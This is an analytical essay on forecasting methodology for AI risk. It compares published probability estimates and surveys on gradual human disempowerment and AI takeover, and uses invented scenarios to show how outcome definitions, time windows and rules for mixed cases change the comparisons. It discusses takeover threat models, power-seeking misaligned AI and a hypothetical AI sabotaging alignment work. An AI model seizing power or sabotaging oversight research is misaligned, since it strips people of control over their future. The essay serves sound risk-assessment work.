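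A forecast with no end date can never resolve as "no" while humanity survives. Humans might still be in charge in 2500 but lose control in 2600, so forecasters who give low probabilities can't be shown to be right.

The timing of scores can also systematically bias calendar forecasts. A question about whether something will happen by 2100 can resolve "yes" at any time before then, but "no" only at the end. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that this gives forecasters who prefer earlier rewards an incentive to exaggerate the probability. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 30% probability, including a 20% probability that it will happen early, and cares one and a half times as much about an early score as a late one. Under the Brier score, the forecaster's best report is about 36%.

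Hoga and Lehmann then examined Metaculus forecasts on questions that had to be settled by August 2024. Of the events given a 25% probability, 23.2% of those with a scheduled date occurred, compared with only 17.1% of those that could happen at any time. The gap remained when they adjusted for topic and compared each forecaster's own predictions. People might also expect disruptive change too soon, which would produce a similar pattern. The questions covered periods much shorter than a century, so the size of the bias may be different for century-long forecasts.

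Forecasters can avoid this problem when the process is slow. A war can begin and end between two dates, but a lasting fall in the labour share that starts between them will still be visible at the second. A forecaster can ask whether the share will be below 10% in 2060, in 2080 and in 2100, instead of whether it will ever fall that low before 2100. Each question can then be answered on a set date, and the forecasts together show how the risk changes over time.

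### Loss of control and visible harm

Forecasters also need to decide which event has to fall inside the window. In the invented history, people pass the point of no return in 2060, but the population doesn't start to collapse until 2120. If a collapse always started exactly 60 years after the point of no return, the probability of a collapse starting by 2100 would equal the probability of passing the point of no return by 2040.

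*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that such a delay is typical, because each step looks like a reasonable response to a practical problem, and people notice their loss only when they can no longer undo it. If that is right, a window for visible harm closes far too late to guide prevention. But visible harm is easier to recognise than the point of no return, and a window for the latter may close before anyone can tell whether people have passed that point.

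A question works better with one date for the loss of control and a later date for judging whether it happened. For example, it could ask whether humans will have permanently lost control by the end of 2100, and be judged in 2125. The judges could then use evidence from the 25 years in between, such as failed attempts to take control back, but would not count a loss that began in 2110. The later date would also leave time to check whether losses that began near the end of the window met a 25-year minimum duration.

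## How the choice of outcome changes comparisons with AI takeover

People who want to reduce AI risks have to divide their effort between gradual disempowerment and AI takeover, so it matters which is more likely. Several writers have published relevant probabilities, but these cover different outcomes and time periods, and the writers also define takeover differently.

The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano (2023) and Andrew Critch (2024) each gave a set of estimates. Carlsmith gave an estimate in 2021 and raised it a year later. David Duvenaud gave his in the interview with Wiblin, recorded in August 2025. The blogger Scott Alexander published estimates in *My AI Opinions* (2026).

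| Who and when | Outcome | Cause | Window | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | AI systems that don't share human values govern the world | AI takeover | No end date | 22% |
| Christiano, 2023 | People irreversibly damage their future in some other way | Very fast technological change | Ten years from powerful AI | 15% |
| Critch, 2024 | Extinction | Loss of control over an early AGI system | By about 2050 | 35% |
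| Critch, 2024 | Extinction | "Industrial dehumanization" | By about 2050 | A further 50% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 and 2022 | Permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone, amounting to an existential catastrophe | Misaligned AI that seeks power | By 2070 | About 5%, later above 10% |
| Duvenaud, 2025 | Destruction of almost everything he values | Any | By 2100 | 70% to 80% |
| Alexander, 2026 | The first AIs that people can't stop want to eliminate humanity | Misaligned AI | No end date | 20% |
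| Alexander, 2026 | Human potential is permanently curtailed in some other way | Partly misaligned AI, an abhorrent regime, war or a bioweapon | No end date | 30% if the previous outcome doesn't happen |

None of these is an estimate of gradual disempowerment as Kulveit and colleagues describe it. Critch's second figure comes closest, but it covers only outcomes in which everyone dies.

### Takeovers without a seizure of power

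Christiano defines takeover as an outcome in which AI systems govern the world and people have failed to build systems that share human values or care a lot about helping people. He doesn't require it to be violent or fast, and he thinks the result might not be terrible. Much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe would count as takeover under this definition.

Gradual disempowerment could also fall under his 15%, which covers outcomes such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or "driving ourselves crazy". It would belong there if the AI systems were well aligned but people lost their influence anyway. His figures are therefore consistent with any probability of gradual disempowerment from almost zero to 37%.

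Christiano's estimates also cover different time windows. He gives a 46% probability that humanity will irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI that makes human labour obsolete. This is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for most people dying in other ways, such as a more destructive war, and the 15% for other irreversible damage. But the 22% has no end date, and it combines 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build with 7% for a later takeover by smarter AI that those systems build.

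When a reader asked about this, Christiano replied that nearly all the takeover probability falls within the ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to separate the rest. The mismatch is therefore small for him. Someone with the same figures who expected half of all takeovers to come after the ten years would have to lower the total from 46% to 35%. Christiano also warns that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% another, so the gap between his 22% and 15% is only weak evidence that he considers takeover more likely.

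Carlsmith's estimate includes some slow cases too. In his argument, people could lose power to many competing AI systems, which could gain it largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful services. But the systems must be misaligned and seek power in unintended ways that have a large impact, for example by causing more than $1 trillion of damage. His 5% therefore excludes a future in which every AI obeys its owner but people still lose their influence. *Threat Model Literature Review* calls the figure a lower bound because some risk scenarios violate his assumptions.

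Some forecasters exclude peaceful cases from takeover. In an online exchange about Duvenaud's interview, one participant put misaligned AI takeover at around 40%, counting only futures in which AIs gain their resources illegitimately. This participant would not count AIs acquiring everything through trade, and thought that outcome fairly unlikely. Another participant objected that very capable AIs could easily get around any rule about how they acquire resources, and proposed considering only what humans have left at the end. This person put extinction at 15% to 30% and expected about 90% of the remaining futures to be permanent disempowerment, which gives a 63% to 77% chance of permanent disempowerment without extinction. The two participants' estimates differ partly because they disagree about AI and partly because they count different outcomes.

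### Dating an extinction

Critch's two estimates are easier to compare because both scenarios end in human extinction. In the first, people lose control of one of the earliest AGI systems. In the second, companies gradually automate enough industries to run an economy without people, and humanity then dies out through pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. He expects between 1% and 10% of people to accept this willingly and to gain power from it until machines replace them too.

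Some cases fit both descriptions. If a loss of control leads to extinction through industrial dehumanization, he counts the extinction under loss of control, because people can no longer prevent it after that point.

Even so, the order of the two depends on which event the forecast dates. Critch places 80% of the loss-of-control risk before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040. He places 80% of the industrial risk between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. His figures therefore imply roughly the following:

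| | Loss of control | Industrial dehumanization |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction has become inevitable by 2040 | 28% to 35% | 40% |
| Everyone has died by 2040 | 28% to 35% | Close to 0% |
| Everyone has died by about 2050 | 35% | 50% |

A forecaster who counts deaths by 2040 would conclude that loss of control is a far greater danger than industrial dehumanization, but would reverse that ranking if the outcome were reaching the point of no return by the same date.

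The 50% is also lower than it would be without the first route. Humanity can reach the second route only in the 65% of futures where it survives the first, so Critch's probability of industrial dehumanization in those futures is about 77%. If researchers could prevent every early loss of control and nothing else changed, his total would fall only from 85% to 77%.

These estimates are unusually high, and readers challenged the second in particular. One doubted that industrial dehumanization could cause extinction by itself if people had solved the control problem. Another pointed out that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction and would have years to notice it coming. Both objections concern extinction, so they are weaker against a permanent loss of influence that leaves people alive and comfortable.

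### Who loses control and how bad it is

Two writers who compared the risks directly seem to reach opposite conclusions. The forum participant who gave "40%-ish" for something close to gradual disempowerment put direct takeover at about 10%, after efforts to prevent it, which makes the gradual outcome about four times as likely. The critique *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* guesses that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

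However, one person could agree with both writers, because they are estimating the probability of different outcomes. The first writer's 40% includes extreme concentration of power among humans. The critic's estimate covers only cases where all humans lose power even though people have solved the technical problem of alignment. Suppose someone gives 36% to power passing to a few humans, 4% to everyone losing it to aligned AI, and 10% to takeover. The first two add up to 40%, which is four times the probability of takeover, while the 4% is about a tenth of the other two combined (46%).

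The critic's comparison also leaves out the kind of gradual disempowerment that the critic finds most distinctive, in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. The critic doubts that this situation would last, because AI systems would be working on alignment at great speed. They might soon solve the problem, in which case people would probably keep control, or sabotage the work, in which case the danger would be an ordinary takeover.

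Duvenaud's estimate depends heavily on his values. Wiblin asked him to divide his probability of a bad outcome between acute and gradual disempowerment, but Duvenaud gave only a total. He counts a future in which more competitive beings replace humanity as bad, even if some of them have interesting lives. He said that if he thought such a future was good, his estimate would drop from 70–80% to 5–10%. The remaining risk would mostly be that of a stable ruling power with the wrong values. His estimate would drop even if his beliefs about what AI will do and who will control it stayed the same.

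Alexander's estimates vary similarly. He calls 20% his "p(doom)", a common shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. If his further 30% applies to the remaining 80% of futures, the probability that humanity is eliminated or permanently held back is 44%.

Alexander would have to give an even higher probability for a loss of control that might turn out well. *My AI Opinions* defines the point of no return as the time when people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them, perhaps because AI ran too much of the economy and government. Alexander gives a 75% probability that AGI arrives by 2045, and a 75% probability that the point of no return follows within 50 years. If the two are independent, there is at least a 56% probability that people will have passed that point by 2095, assuming no nuclear war and no international pause in AI research.

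He also gives a 40% probability that life in 2100 will look like utopia to the people living it, but only 20% that it would look like utopia to us as well. The difference includes futures where entertainment keeps people very happy while they lose important parts of human life. A forecaster has to decide whether those people are disempowered, because they wouldn't complain of it themselves.

### Three questions for AI researchers

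Surveys might seem to offer a better comparison, since everyone answers the same question. But the best-known question, from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, covers extinction and severe disempowerment together and doesn't ask how either would come about. Besides the versions with and without a 100-year limit, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a third, about human inability to control AI. Each respondent saw at most one of the three:

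| Cause of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median in the second row is twice the median in the first, but they can't both be right. Any catastrophe that happens because people can't control advanced AI is also caused by AI advances, so the second row's narrower question should get the same answer as the first or a lower one.

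This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error, which is the typical size of a random difference between samples like these. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with the narrower question's mean 4.8 points higher and its median again twice as high. The medians exaggerate the gap, because many people answer in round numbers and a small shift can move the median from one round number to the next.

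One possible explanation is the wording of the questions. People often judge a detailed scenario more likely than a general one that includes it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Respondents can picture a mechanism when a question mentions a loss of control, but they have to think of one themselves when it refers to "future AI advances".

Some respondents may also have assumed that people will be unable to control advanced AI, when they should have included the chance of that in their answer. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance of this inability, and a 25% chance that it would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment. The correct answer is 10%, but a respondent who took the inability as given would say 25%. The outcome may also have seemed to follow almost automatically, because people who can't control their AI systems already sound partly disempowered. The survey results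 can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

Subtracting the second row from the first therefore doesn't give a valid estimate for catastrophes other than loss of control, including the gradual kind. With the medians, the result is −5%.

The answer format also mattered. The survey asked almost all respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" had a mean of 9%, below all three means in the table, although the category is at least as broad. Having to assign probability to other outcomes as well probably made respondents more careful about extreme ones.

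Question format can change estimates by much more than this. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a related study in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed. Only 15% of those contacted took the paper's survey, so the respondents may not represent the field.

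### Newer answers to the same question

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the first of the three questions. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers.

Kauk also asked each model for the most likely cause. "Rogue AI" accounted for 88% of answers and competitive pressures for 10%. The second category is close to gradual disempowerment, since its examples include companies that automate human labour until people depend on AI. On these figures, takeover might seem about nine times as likely as gradual disempowerment.

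But each model had to choose a single cause. A model that attributed 55% of the risk to rogue AI and 45% to competition would have named rogue AI every time, so the 88% can't be used to divide the 10% among causes. The answers also add little independent evidence. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the models' training.

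The Harvard survey, in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, used the same question but added an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The event was a March 2026 talk and discussion with Nate Soares, who argued that advanced AI could cause extinction and also co-wrote the survey report. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% didn't change their answer.

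People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most, with 60% raising them and none lowering them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The event may have taught newcomers something, but it mainly presented one speaker's case, and some people may have felt pressure to agree. Only about half of the 180 attendees completed both surveys. Respondents chose from seven ranges instead of writing a number, which makes their answers harder to compare with those of the AI researchers.

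The extra instruction could account for much of the difference between the two groups. Christiano puts the probability of takeover at 22%, given that people will try to prevent it. For takeover by the systems humans build, his estimate is 15% with such efforts and about 50% without them. Alexander's estimate likewise rises from 20% to 50% if companies take only the precautions that ordinary commercial incentives encourage. Such an assumption can therefore more than double an estimate for the same outcome and time window.

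The Harvard audience answered a single question covering both extinction and disempowerment, so the survey can't be used to compare gradual disempowerment with takeover. Someone who answered 70% might have assigned almost all of that probability to one of the two outcomes.

### One thousand futures

An invented example can show the effect of changing only the outcome. Suppose a forecaster considers 1,000 equally likely futures. AI takes over before 2100 in 150 of them. In another 300, the human share of control falls below half by then without a takeover. In the remaining 550, people keep most of their control.

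All 150 takeovers are permanent, and half lead to extinction or collapse before 2100. People eventually reverse 180 of the 300 gradual losses, and 15 of the 300 end in extinction or collapse before 2100.

| Outcome that counts | Gradual losses | Takeovers | Gradual losses for each takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human share of control falls below half | 300 | 150 | 2 |
| Permanent loss of control | 120 | 150 | 0.8 |
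| Extinction or collapse by 2100 | 15 | 75 | 0.2 |

Depending on the outcome chosen, the forecaster can truthfully say that gradual disempowerment is twice as likely as takeover or only a fifth as likely. The ranking reverses between the first row and the second because people can undo many gradual losses but, in this example, no takeovers. The gap widens in the third row because gradual losses rarely kill many people before 2100.

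A longer window could reverse the order again. If another 75 gradual losses led to extinction or collapse in the following century, and no more takeovers did, the last row would become 90 gradual losses to 75 takeovers.

Forecasters sometimes compare figures from different rows by accident. Someone who takes the 300 from the first row and the 75 from the third would conclude that gradual disempowerment is four times as likely as takeover, but that ratio doesn't hold for any single outcome. Forecasters make the same mistake when they compare a forecast that the human share of control will fall below half with a forecast of extinction from AI.

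### Mixed cases

The example assumes that every future is clearly one kind or the other. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he considers a mixture most likely, in which people go some way towards gradual disempowerment and then either fail to align a later AI or face a much faster takeover. If he is right, the rule for classifying mixed cases could matter more than any other choice.

Suppose that in 60 of the 150 takeovers, people had already lost half of their control before AI seized the rest. The forecaster could count these in several ways:

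| Rule for the 60 mixed futures | Permanent gradual losses | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Count them by how people lost the last of their control | 120 | 150 |
| Count them by how the loss began | 180 | 90 |
| Count them under both | 180 | 150 |
| List them separately | 120 | 90, plus 60 mixed |

Takeover is the greater risk under the first rule, which the earlier table used, but gradual disempowerment is twice as likely as takeover under the second. Critch's rule differs from both because it depends on when people could no longer prevent the outcome. It would count the mixed futures as gradual disempowerment if the early loss of influence had already made the takeover unavoidable.

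Counting them under both is reasonable if readers know about it, but the two figures then add up to 330 even though only 270 futures contain a permanent loss. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which asked about several routes to catastrophe, warns that its scenarios were not mutually exclusive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that outcomes such as extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment may also overlap, so adding their probabilities without checking could count some futures twice.

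Listing mixed cases separately is the best rule because readers can then apply whichever other rule they prefer. It still requires a threshold for how much control people must already have lost for a takeover to count as mixed. The threshold in the example is half, and lowering it to 10% would make more takeovers count as mixed.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison of the two risks is fair if both estimates use the same outcome, time window, and assumption about how hard people will try to prevent a loss of control. It also needs a written rule for cases that mix the two. The easiest way to meet these conditions is to ask one question and have the forecaster divide 100% among the answers.

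The question could be whether humans will have permanently lost most of their control by the end of 2100, with the same test of permanence whatever the cause. For the invented futures, the forecaster would answer:

| By the end of 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Permanent loss without any takeover | 12% |
| Permanent loss through a takeover, when people still had at least half of their control | 9% |
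| Permanent loss through a takeover, after people had lost more than half | 6% |
| No permanent loss of most control | 73% |

This format prevents the contradiction in the survey of AI researchers, because no part can exceed the total. Forecasters could add separate probabilities for extinction, or for a temporary loss, without changing these four. They could also say how many of the losses they would welcome, which would have made Duvenaud's estimate much easier to interpret.

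Using the same cutoff date for both risks still makes the faster one look more likely. Forecasters should therefore give probabilities for several dates, such as 2050, 2100 and 2150, so that readers can see whether gradual disempowerment is less likely than AI takeover or would just happen later.

The answers don't directly give the benefit of preventing takeovers, either. Even if governments and companies stopped every takeover, people in the 6% of cases would already have lost more than half of their control and might never regain it. In some of the 9% of cases, people might go on to lose that much control gradually too. To estimate the benefit, forecasters would have to answer the question again, assuming that no AI ever seizes power.
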